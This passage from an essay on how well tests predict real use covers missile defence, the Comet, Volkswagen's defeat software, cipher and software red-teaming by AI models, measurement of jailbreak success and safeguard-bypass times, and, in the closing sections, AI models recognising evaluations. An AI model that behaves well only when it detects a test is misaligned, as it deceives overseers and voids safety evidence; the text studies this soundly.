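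Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, applies the idea to the US system for shooting down long-range missiles. An interceptor rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which finds the incoming warhead by its heat and collides with it in space. Two earlier programmes had hit their targets in two of six tests. The later record, up to September 2007, was as follows:

| Period | Tests | Hits |
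|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 3 | 1 |
| 2001–2002 | 5 | 4 |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 |
| 2006–2007 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The total includes a 2004 test in which the interceptor failed to launch, although hitting the target was not an official goal of that test. It leaves out a 2007 attempt that the testers abandoned because the target missile malfunctioned.

The interceptors hit their targets under favourable conditions. The defenders knew when and from where the target would arrive, and the target carried a beacon or satellite-navigation equipment that helped guide the interceptor early in its flight. An enemy might also release decoys to confuse the kill vehicle. Two early flights, which weren't meant to hit anything, included balloons of several sizes and decoys shaped like warheads, but the testers then used fewer and simpler decoys. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's testing director, told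 Congress in 2000 that the large balloon in use looked so different from the warhead in infrared that the kill vehicle could easily tell them apart.

In 2001, the programme's director, Ronald Kadish, still welcomed some failures, saying that without them "we are not pushing the envelope sufficiently". A test failed on 11 December 2002, and six days later President Bush ordered the system's deployment. From then on, a miss would suggest that a defence already in service didn't work. Spinardi argues that fear of failure led the agency to choose tests likely to succeed. Between 2002 and his 2008 paper, no interception test included decoys, and none took place at night, when an unlit warhead might look different to a heat sensor.

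Kadish had a good reason for starting with simple tests, since engineers who add many difficulties at once may not be able to tell why an interceptor missed. The 2006 and 2007 tests were also harder in some ways, because the target came from a new direction and an operational radar guided the interceptor. But starting simple makes sense only if the tests get harder over time, and their use of decoys had become less demanding.

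The December 2002 failure showed how an easier test can hide a fault. The kill vehicle didn't separate from its rocket because vibration had broken a pin in an electronic circuit. The weakness had not appeared on earlier flights because foam had protected the equipment from some of the vibration.

Later tests included decoys again, and in 2017 an interceptor hit a target of intercontinental range for the first time. By the end of 2023, interceptors had hit their targets in 12 of about 20 attempts since 1999. Even if all of these tests had been realistic and used the same equipment, 12 hits in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 81%. Each flight cost roughly $100 million when Spinardi was writing, so the agency couldn't quickly narrow that range. For comparison, engineers ran 165 flight tests of the interceptors for Safeguard, a US system deployed in 1975.

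### The fuselage that lasted too long

Testers can also make a specimen unlike the real thing without realising it. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, flew so high that its cabin had to be pressurised on every flight. Each flight stretched the metal of the fuselage slightly and then let it relax. The British public inquiry chaired by Lord Cohen gave these figures for how often each fuselage had gone through this before it failed:

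| Fuselage | Pressurisations |
|---|---|
| Test section at de Havilland | About 18,000 |
| Comet G-ALYP, lost in January 1954 | 1,290 |
| Comet G-ALYY, lost in April 1954 | 900 |
| Comet G-ALYU, tested after the accidents | 3,060 |

The test section lasted 14 times as long as one lost aircraft and 20 times as long as the other. Before the repeated tests, de Havilland's engineers had checked the cabin's strength by raising the pressure in the same section to as much as twice the normal level. This permanently stretched the metal at the highly stressed corners of the windows. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the corners. Later pressurisations had to overcome this squeeze before they could pull the corners apart, so fatigue cracks took much longer than usual to form in this section.

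After the accidents, investigators took G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and put it in a tank of water. They pumped more water into the cabin and let it out again to imitate further flights. The cabin split after 1,830 of these cycles. Water was safer than air because it stores much less energy under pressure, so the fuselage would not explode.

The Comet supports Downer's remark that failures often happen for reasons nobody had thought of. De Havilland's engineers could have listed many differences between their specimen and an airliner without suspecting that the strength test had prolonged the specimen's life. Investigators could explain this difference once they had compared the specimen with aircraft from service, and engineers now avoid it by using separate specimens for strength and fatigue tests.

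### Tests on the open road

Testing a system where people will use it avoids some of these problems. Netflix breaks parts of its live service, and Waymo has a driving record on public roads. But such tests can also change the setting in which they are run. Marres and Stark argue that many modern tests take place in society and also test society itself, because the testers alter people's surroundings to carry them out.

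*Put to the test*, a post about the special issue that their essay introduced, describes Marres's study of intelligent vehicle trials in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. The trials were meant to assess vehicles and road users, but she argues that they can also test society. People respond to such trials in ways the engineers didn't plan. The artist James Bridle, for instance, trapped a self-driving car inside a circle of salt on the road. Results from the first few cars on a street may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once there are thousands and pedestrians have learned how to make them stop.

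A test's effects can also spread far beyond the test site. After the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, photographic film at Kodak in New York State developed foggy patches. A company physicist traced them to packaging made from corn husks, which fallout had contaminated in Indiana, 1,300 miles from the explosion. Volunteers in St Louis later collected children's milk teeth and found that those of children born in 1954 contained four times as much radioactive strontium-90 as those of children born in 1951. Marres and Stark describe the survey as an important moment in the campaign for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

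### Weapons that nobody explodes

The United States tested nuclear weapons underground until 1992, by which time it had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, 828 of them underground in Nevada, according to Smith (2025). Since then, it has had to judge whether its ageing weapons would work without being able to explode any of them as a test. It relies on laboratory work, field work and computer simulations, according to the Stimson Center's *The Chapter on US Nuclear Testing Must be Closed*. Technicians take sample weapons apart to look for decay. Scientists run experiments that compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and check their simulations against records of old tests.

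The weapons laboratories compare a weapon's margin, M, with the uncertainty, U, in the calculation. In an invented example, the first stage of a bomb must release energy equal to at least 5 kilotons of TNT to set off the second. If the designers expect 8 kilotons, give or take 1.5, then

M / U = (8 − 5) / 1.5 = 2

A ratio well above 1 is reassuring if U includes everything that could go wrong. The designers estimate U partly from simulations that they adjusted to fit old explosions, so they must judge how closely a weapon with decades-old or replaced parts still resembles the ones that exploded. Gusterson (2005) reports that even a change of epoxy glue could worry them.

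Judging whether a test resembles real use requires some knowledge that was never written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designers rely on skills they can't fully express in words or equations. If they retired without training successors, a country would have to partly reinvent the weapons. The designers whose interviews MacKenzie (1996) discusses in *Knowing Machines* themselves stressed that they depended on human judgement.

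US nuclear weapons designers relied on indirect evidence of reliability even before explosive testing ended in 1992. Showing with 95% confidence that one type of weapon fails less than 5% of the time would take about 60 explosions without a failure, by the rule of three, and most of the 1,054 US tests served other purposes, such as trying out new designs. The explosions were valuable mainly because they could reveal errors in the designers' theories, and simulations adjusted to fit old results may repeat those errors.

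On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. Goodman and Mallin question that decision in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* Days after the announcement, Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, discusses the common claim that simulations are now good enough to make explosions unnecessary. A new explosion would severely test some predictions, but it would use up one weapon of one type, and people would still have to judge how similar other weapons were to it.

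### Measuring the likeness

Engineers and statisticians can reply that they can use data, rather than opinion, to judge how closely a test resembles real use. In the 1990s, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories promoted the use of an operational profile, which is a list of the tasks users give a system with an estimate of how often each occurs. For the lift, a tester could record a month of trips in a similar building. If the car is full on 5% of those trips, it should be full on about 5% of the test trips.

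The profile needn't be perfect. Suppose no kind of trip is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, and that each kind is equally likely to fail in both. Then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in the test

After 30,000 test trips without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the test is below 1 in 10,000. If she underestimated how common some trips are by no more than a factor of three, she can say with the same confidence that the rate in real use is below 3 in 10,000. A difference between the test and real use is therefore not much reason to worry by itself.

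The calculation breaks down for conditions that the test left out altogether, because k is then infinite. None of the shuttle's earlier launches had been in such cold, and the required bird tests did not include a flock of geese. A critic who can name a missing condition has a much stronger case than one who says only that every test is artificial. The tester can then add that condition to the test or forbid use of the system under it.

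The condition missing from a test can be as ordinary as a long running time. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. MacKenzie traces the failure to an error of 0.0001% in how the software represented time. The designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place, but this one had been running for about 100. Its clock was wrong by about a third of a second, and the missile travelled more than half a kilometre in that time. After eight hours, the error would have been only about 50 metres. Testers who ran the battery only as long as the designers expected could have done thousands of trials without seeing a miss.

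Operational profiles also go out of date. Passengers may use a lift differently once a restaurant opens on the top floor. An AI company can sample conversations from its current service to test a new model, but customers may ask for different things once the new model can do more.

### Why airliners are so safe

Service records provide a further check. From the 1980s, regulators let twin-engine airliners fly further from the nearest airport if the fleet's engines had proved reliable enough. For flights up to 180 minutes away, the target was about one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. A hundred such aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would accumulate 730,000 engine hours in a year and have about 15 shutdowns at that rate. Regulators could therefore check within a year or so whether the engines were as reliable as predicted. The shutdown rate is a poor guide to the risk of events that stop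 both engines at once, such as hitting a flock of geese.

Airliners have become far safer than anyone could have shown by testing them before they entered service. This seems to count against the sceptics, because we might expect many more crashes if tests were a poor guide to real use. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) explains that manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for enormous numbers of hours, and investigators learn from the accidents. Engineers know how a new airliner will behave mostly because it resembles older ones with long records. There are far fewer nuclear reactors, and their designs vary more, so Downer thinks engineers can't predict their behaviour in the same way.

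If Downer is right, aviation's record counts against the strongest form of the sceptical view, though it doesn't prove that the laboratory tests were realistic. For decades engineers have judged that one airliner is enough like another, and although each judgement was open to dispute, they have usually been right.

People can still misjudge whether a test resembles real use when a small change matters more than they realise. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as similar enough to earlier 737s that pilots would need little extra training. But it had added software that could repeatedly push the nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. Earlier 737s didn't have this software, so their long record could not reveal the fault. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

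Service records also have gaps. The National Academies, which advise the US government, noted that most systems for collecting aviation data weren't designed to spot hazards that arise from unusual combinations of minor factors. People can also disagree about what happened in service. MacKenzie recounts that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot missile system's supporters and critics drew opposite conclusions about its performance from the same events. There is hardly any experience of using nuclear weapons, or missile defences against a nuclear attack, so people have to rely far more on the judgement that a test is realistic than they do for an airliner.

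## What it shows when skilled attackers fail

Failure rates measured in ordinary use are a poor guide to what a thief can do, because a thief chooses the inputs. The building manager can hire skilled people to look for a way to reach the top floor by lift before a thief does. If they search for a month and find nothing, she has to decide how strongly that suggests a thief would fail too.

When skilled attackers fail to break a system, security specialists usually treat the failure as a lower limit on the effort an attack would take, for attackers with a stated skill, budget and access. For example, Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives a safe a TL-30 rating if it keeps out expert testers for 30 minutes of working time with a listed set of tools. The owner can then arrange for guards to arrive within 30 minutes. The test doesn't show whether the safe would keep out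 burglars who had an hour or a better tool.

The same idea works for software if the testers state their assumptions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call these assumptions a threat model. They think a convincing threat model for an AI system must at least let attackers know the system's design and how it was trained, and send it their own inputs. They also object to artificially limiting attackers' computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one hasn't made the system more robust.

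Testers can also measure how many hours it takes to break in. If a team has the same chance of breaking in during every hour it works, the rule of three applies. After 300 hours without a break-in, the manager can say with 95% confidence that the team would need more than 100 hours on average. But real attackers try their most promising ideas early, so their chance of success usually falls as they work. The figure also applies only to that team, and another may have an idea that works in an afternoon.

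### Trusting a cipher

Cryptographers depend heavily on failed attacks, because they can't prove outright that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. They publish a cipher's design and invite everyone to break it. Dustin Moody, a mathematician at NIST, told Communications of the ACM that the most they can ever say is that many smart people have studied a cipher for years and know of no attack that looks viable.

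Cryptographers are also strict about what counts as broken. In the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared them with researchers who defend AI models. A cipher's designers may aim to keep an attacker's chance of success at 2^−128, and cryptographers call the cipher broken if someone raises it to 2^−127, which is still hopeless in practice. The AI researchers were content to stop half of all attacks, and called a defence broken when every attack succeeded. Cryptographers therefore often learn of a weakness long before a criminal could use it.

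Researchers also look for warning signs by attacking weakened versions of a cipher. Many ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers test how many rounds they can break, much as engineers load a wing until it snaps. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported attacks by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview on several weakened ciphers. The model made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical, and the full version of the cipher it targets, AES-128, has ten rounds. The model also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer, where the best earlier attack needed about 2^86 steps.

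Claude ended its first runs on AES by reporting that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and repeatedly stopped it from switching to easier targets, and within days Claude had the main idea for the attack. Human researchers may also leave a famous cipher alone because they assume that others have tried everything. To the extent that they do, the length of time a cipher has gone unbroken overstates how hard people have tried to break it.

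### SIKE

SIKE was an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, the method behind it, in 2011. Ten years later, Costello (2021) made ten points in support of SIKE in *The Case for SIKE*. In July 2022, SIKE was still a candidate in a NIST competition that had begun with 69 schemes. At the end of that month, Castryck and Decru (2022) showed how to break it on a single processor core in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*.

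According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the attack broke the weakest version of SIKE in less than an hour and the strongest in about 20 hours. It broke a smaller version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in less than five minutes.

According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Decru was trying to extend the method for another purpose when he saw that his approach might work as an attack. He and Castryck then came across a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before Jao and De Feo proposed their method. They needed only a day or two more to complete the attack.

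The years of review severely tested the scheme for the kinds of weaknesses that reviewers knew how to look for, but were unlikely to expose one that required Kani's theorem. There had been a hint, since the scheme made users publish some extra information about their secret keys. Sutherland notes that this had always been a concern, but nobody had turned it into an attack.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied in 2022 to SIKE's eleven years, would have given it a 92% chance of surviving another year. One early break doesn't refute that forecast. But the formula counts only years, and a year in which five people look for a weakness is much weaker evidence of security than a year in which five hundred do.

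AI can add a lot of effort in little time. HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

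A result from the end of November 2026 shows how an attack can change experts' confidence in a system without breaking it. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that threatens, in theory, the family of mathematical problems behind two of NIST's new standards. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports a review group's preliminary finding that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of those standards. Anthropic nevertheless has less long-term confidence in that family of problems, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Three other papers released at the same time raised its confidence in a related family.

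Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people should encourage those with the best AI models to try to break ciphers, because nothing would make us trust cryptography more. For that to work, AI companies also have to publish their failures. Free Press Journal concludes that they will need to share what they tried, which ciphers held up and how much effort they spent. Otherwise outsiders can't distinguish a cipher that withstood the best models from one that nobody tested.

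### RSA in 2026

RSA, a cipher from 1977, is secure only as long as attackers can't split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers factor ever larger numbers in public to find out how long the keys need to be. "Achieving computational records regularly is necessary" for this, Nadia Heninger said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), after her team had factored a number of 829 bits. That record stood for six years and then fell twice in one month:

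| Date | Size | Who | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 829 bits | Researchers in France and the United States | 2,700 years on one processor core |
| September 2026 | 862 bits | Eric Lu of Cognition, with the AI agent Devin | 13 years on one graphics processor (GPU) |
| September 2026 | 896 bits | Stephen Weis of Anthropic, with Claude | About 30 years on one GPU |

Neither new record needed a better algorithm. The AI agents helped adapt existing free software to run on GPUs. Lu valued the computing at about $414,000 and estimated that the main stage had become about ten times cheaper than the best public methods, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The old record therefore partly reflected how little engineering had gone into the problem.

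Cryptographers can still estimate the cost of attacking longer keys with this algorithm, because its running time grows roughly in proportion to

exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where N is the number to be factored. By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as Weis's 896-bit number, or 900 GPU-years. The 2,048 GPUs he used at the peak could do that in a little over five months, if memory and other practical limits didn't get in the way. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports his view that organisations with large data centres are increasingly able to attack such keys. A 2048-bit key, the current minimum, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or a trillion GPU-years.

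That figure is reassuring only about the known algorithm. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk wrote that several people had told him so. Nobody produced any evidence, and the papers that Anthropic released days later didn't affect RSA. But a record of failed attempts couldn't have proved the rumour false.

The cost of an attack also depends on what attackers want and what they can reach. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes two weaknesses that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human experts, found in old 1024-bit RSA systems. The first allows an attack that undermines a protection for digital signatures and improves on the best earlier attack 1,600-fold, but only if the attacker controls about half or more of the data that the victim signs. The second reduces the average cost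 of factoring each further key in a large batch to about a thirtieth. An estimate for a single key can therefore greatly overstate the cost per key for an attacker who wants thousands.

Access can matter even more. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* covers another 2026 result, an attack by researchers in San Diego and Nancy on a basic form of RSA that some security devices use. For a 2048-bit key, it takes 2^90 operations instead of 2^112, about four million times fewer. But the attacker must first get the device that holds the key to answer billions of requests, and a well-run service would probably notice and block the requests.

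### Does old code run out of flaws?

If attackers search the same program for years and its developers fix every flaw the attackers find, fewer flaws should remain. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked for this effect in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are known for reviewing code carefully. For each security flaw reported over seven and a half years, they worked out when it had entered the code.

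Of the OpenBSD flaws in the study, 62% had been there since before it began. People reported these old flaws less and less often, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. This suggests that OpenBSD was improving with age, though it could also mean that fewer people were searching or that only the difficult flaws were left. Any improvement was slow, since the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years after the start of the study, even with many capable people looking.

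Some of the difficult flaws remained. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for two decades of further review. The search took about a thousand runs of the model and cost less than $20,000. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

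Google had already reported a similar case in *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). AI-written fuzzing programs had exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and according to Google, the existing fuzzing programs written by people couldn't have found it.

The earlier fuzzing therefore had zero severity as a test for the OpenSSL flaw, and evidently low severity for the one in FFmpeg, where the faulty line ran five million times without the conditions that make it go wrong. The fuzzing still removed many easier flaws, and its clean results were a fair guide to what an attack would cost with the tools of the time. That cost can fall sharply when better tools appear, even if the program stays the same.

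Defenders can use the same tools, with the old flaws as a positive control. They can run a new tool on an unrepaired copy of OpenBSD and see whether it finds the 27-year-old flaw. If it does, its failure to find flaws in another program is stronger evidence that there are none to find. The control is weaker for an AI model whose training data described the flaw.

### Defences that only their authors couldn't break

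An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows. In the 2010s, researchers discovered that image changes too small for a person to notice could make classifiers mistake one object for another. Many people proposed defences, tested them by attacking their own classifiers, and often reported that the attacks had failed.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences, all accepted at a leading conference in 2018. They acted as adaptive attackers, who design an attack after studying the particular defence. Seven of the nine relied on the same weakness. They made the usual attacks go astray without making the classifier any harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and one partly. These are three of their results, as the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack:

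| Defence | Authors' own attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding the colours, plus training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a second network | 46% | 9% |

The two remaining defences lived up to their claims, but the claims were modest. The stronger one got 47% of the images right.

The defences' designers could have seen from the results that the failed attacks were flawed. In the first example, an attack prepared without access to the classifier lowered its accuracy to 67%, but one that used full access lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an outsider can, so the second attack must have been badly designed. Athalye and colleagues also suggest a test that amounts to a positive control. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed,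 so an attack that still fails is flawed.

Researchers responded to the criticism, and by 2020 nearly all those who proposed defences also tried adaptive attacks on them, compared with a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined 13 recent defences and broke them all. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences in general would fail. It does show that the designers' failure to break these 13 was little evidence that they were secure.

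Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, blames this partly on incentives, without accusing anyone of cheating. A researcher who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because journals and conferences rarely accept negative results. Good attacks also take time, and even someone with Schneier's security mindset may not find enough of it to break her own defence. Much the same has since happened with language models, where adaptive attackers have got past defences that had stopped standard attacks.

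An outsider's failure to break a system is therefore usually better evidence that it is secure than its author's failure, at least if the outsider is equally skilled and had something to gain by succeeding. It still can't show that no attack would succeed.

### What makes results comparable

AI companies and researchers often report an attack success rate, the percentage of forbidden requests for which attackers got a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound for reasons unrelated to chance, so a lower rate may not mean a safer model.

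Some comparisons of attack success rates compare different quantities. One published study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival's. But for each request, the researchers collected 392 answers with their own attack and picked the most harmful, while they collected only one with the rival's. A model that gives a harmful answer on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to an older model up to 50 times each, with no special attack, they got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though a different program judged the answers.

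The judging program is the oracle here, and it makes mistakes. If attackers really succeed with probability α, the expected reported rate is

(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose attackers succeed half the time against each of two models. The judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, those rates are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but the reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second model looks much less safe.

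The requests may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had used as examples of forbidden political activity, and found that only one clearly broke the company's rules. They recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring, compare only matching quantities, check that each request is forbidden, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. None of this matters to a red team that only wants examples of failures to repair.

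The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also measures how long its experts take to get round a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons, the experts found a general way round the safeguards in about 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second. They had got round the safeguards of every system they had tested.

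Expert hours are closer to what a safe's rating measures than a success rate is, and they can show progress even when every attack eventually succeeds. But two measurements are very little data. If the time to a break varied as randomly as the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, two equally well-protected models would produce a gap that large, in that direction, about once in 43 comparisons. The experts may also have become more skilled between the two tests, in which case the real improvement is larger than it looks. The hours also measure only how long it takes to find a break for the first time. Anyone who learns of it afterwards may be able to use it in minutes, so the company also has to notice and repair breaks quickly.

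### Red-teaming for show

Critics suspect that some red-teaming is meant mainly to reassure the public. Michael Feffer and colleagues raise this suspicion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta note that specialists don't agree on what an AI red team should examine or how to judge its work. A company can therefore choose a weak team, an easy target and a short deadline, and truthfully announce that its red team found nothing serious. By Kaur's formula, that result is weak evidence that the model is safe unless the same team would usually have succeeded against a dangerous one.

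Majumdar and colleagues still defend red teaming, provided the company records each problem, decides which matter most, fixes those, and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. They agree that without these steps the exercise is only a performance. They also want red teams to examine the whole system in which people will use a model, starting before anybody builds it.

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues respond to the further criticism that companies' own teams know too much about the product, share its makers' idea of harm and have members who are too alike. They opened red-teaming to the public. In the autumn of 2024, 457 people enrolled in an American exercise to try to make AI systems give harmful advice about food, plan nonsensical journeys or reveal the endings of films. A later exercise, organised with Singapore's government,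 looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

A crowd of volunteers can find problems that a company's staff wouldn't recognise, such as an insult that only speakers of one language would notice. It is less suited to finding dangers that require rare expertise. If 457 volunteers failed to get useful instructions for a biological weapon, the company would learn little about what a trained biologist could get, and the volunteers might not recognise a useful instruction.

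## Systems that behave differently when tested

Anyone who uses a test to predict how a system will behave in real use assumes that being tested doesn't change its behaviour. A test that leaves out cold weather or flocks of geese can mislead, but engineers can add the missing condition once they think of it. A system that responds to the test itself is harder to deal with, because any remaining sign of a test may be enough to change its behaviour.

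The lift's manufacturer could easily build a system that behaves differently when tested. Inspectors press all 28 buttons at once, which passengers hardly ever do. The program could respond to this by running the lift slowly and carefully for the next week. The manager's testers would then record a week of perfect trips in a mode that passengers will never use.

### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

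Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. Before a car goes on sale in the United States, it has to pass a test in which a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 had software to cheat on this test. The software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

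Volkswagen's software could detect a pollution test from simple measurements. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. During a test, the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while nobody steers.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing three cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had asked for the study. CAFEE (2019), a set of slides from the university's emissions centre, lists the award as about $69,000 and the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

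Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe how they put portable instruments in the cars and drove five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's air regulator also tested the two Volkswagens on rollers. The results for nitrogen oxides were as follows:

| Car | On rollers | On the road |
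|---|---|---|
| Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The Jetta therefore polluted roughly 30 to 65 times as much on the road as on the rollers. Ordinary differences between the tests couldn't easily explain this. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since cold engines usually give off more nitrogen oxides. Both Volkswagens were about 8% heavier on the road than the rollers were set to simulate, far too little to explain the gap. None of the cars indicated a malfunction. The researchers also ran the portable instruments alongside the laboratory's own to compare their readings. The BMW met the limit on most of the routes, so it was possible for a diesel car to do so.

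The measurements still didn't reveal the cause. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. An exhaust system that worked badly on hills and in traffic could have produced the same pattern. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen did not admit to installing the software until September 2015, after regulators had investigated.

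The laboratory results correctly showed that the cars could meet the limit, but the test had almost no chance of detecting cars that exceeded it on the road. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped, and routine checks of cars already in use hadn't revealed the problem either.

A week after issuing the violation notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software and warned manufacturers that it might require additional tests. A manufacturer can't easily program a car to recognise a test whose details it doesn't know. European officials had begun work on a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, using data supplied mostly by members of the group drafting the new rules. The European Union has since made road tests compulsory for new models.

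### How recognition weakens a clean record

Suppose a system recognises a share a of all tests and never fails in those. In the other tests it fails with probability p, as it does in real use. It then passes all n tests with probability

[1 − (1 − a)p]^n

Setting this equal to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives an upper limit on the failure rate in use of about

3 / [n(1 − a)]

Only the unrecognised tests count. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the limits are:

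| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Upper limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

A tester who knew that the system recognised 90% of her tests could run 30,000 and get back to a limit of 0.1%. But she usually doesn't know the share, and if it is 100%, no number of tests will help. Combining different kinds of test may not help much either. Kaur points out that if an AI model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the combined results can reveal no more about the model than that policy does.

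The formula assumes that the system never mistakes real use for a test. If it does so in a share b of real use, and behaves well then too, the limit on its overall failure rate in use becomes

3(1 − b) / [n(1 − a)]

If a system can't tell tests from real use, a equals b and the limit returns to 3/n, no matter how often the system takes something for a test. The clean record loses value only if the system suspects a test more often during tests than in real use.

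### What AI models can recognise

Evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can arise without a dishonest programmer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that partly separated test questions from ordinary conversations, even in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The separation became clearer after developers trained the models on examples of good answers.

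One way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of models carrying out tasks as agents.

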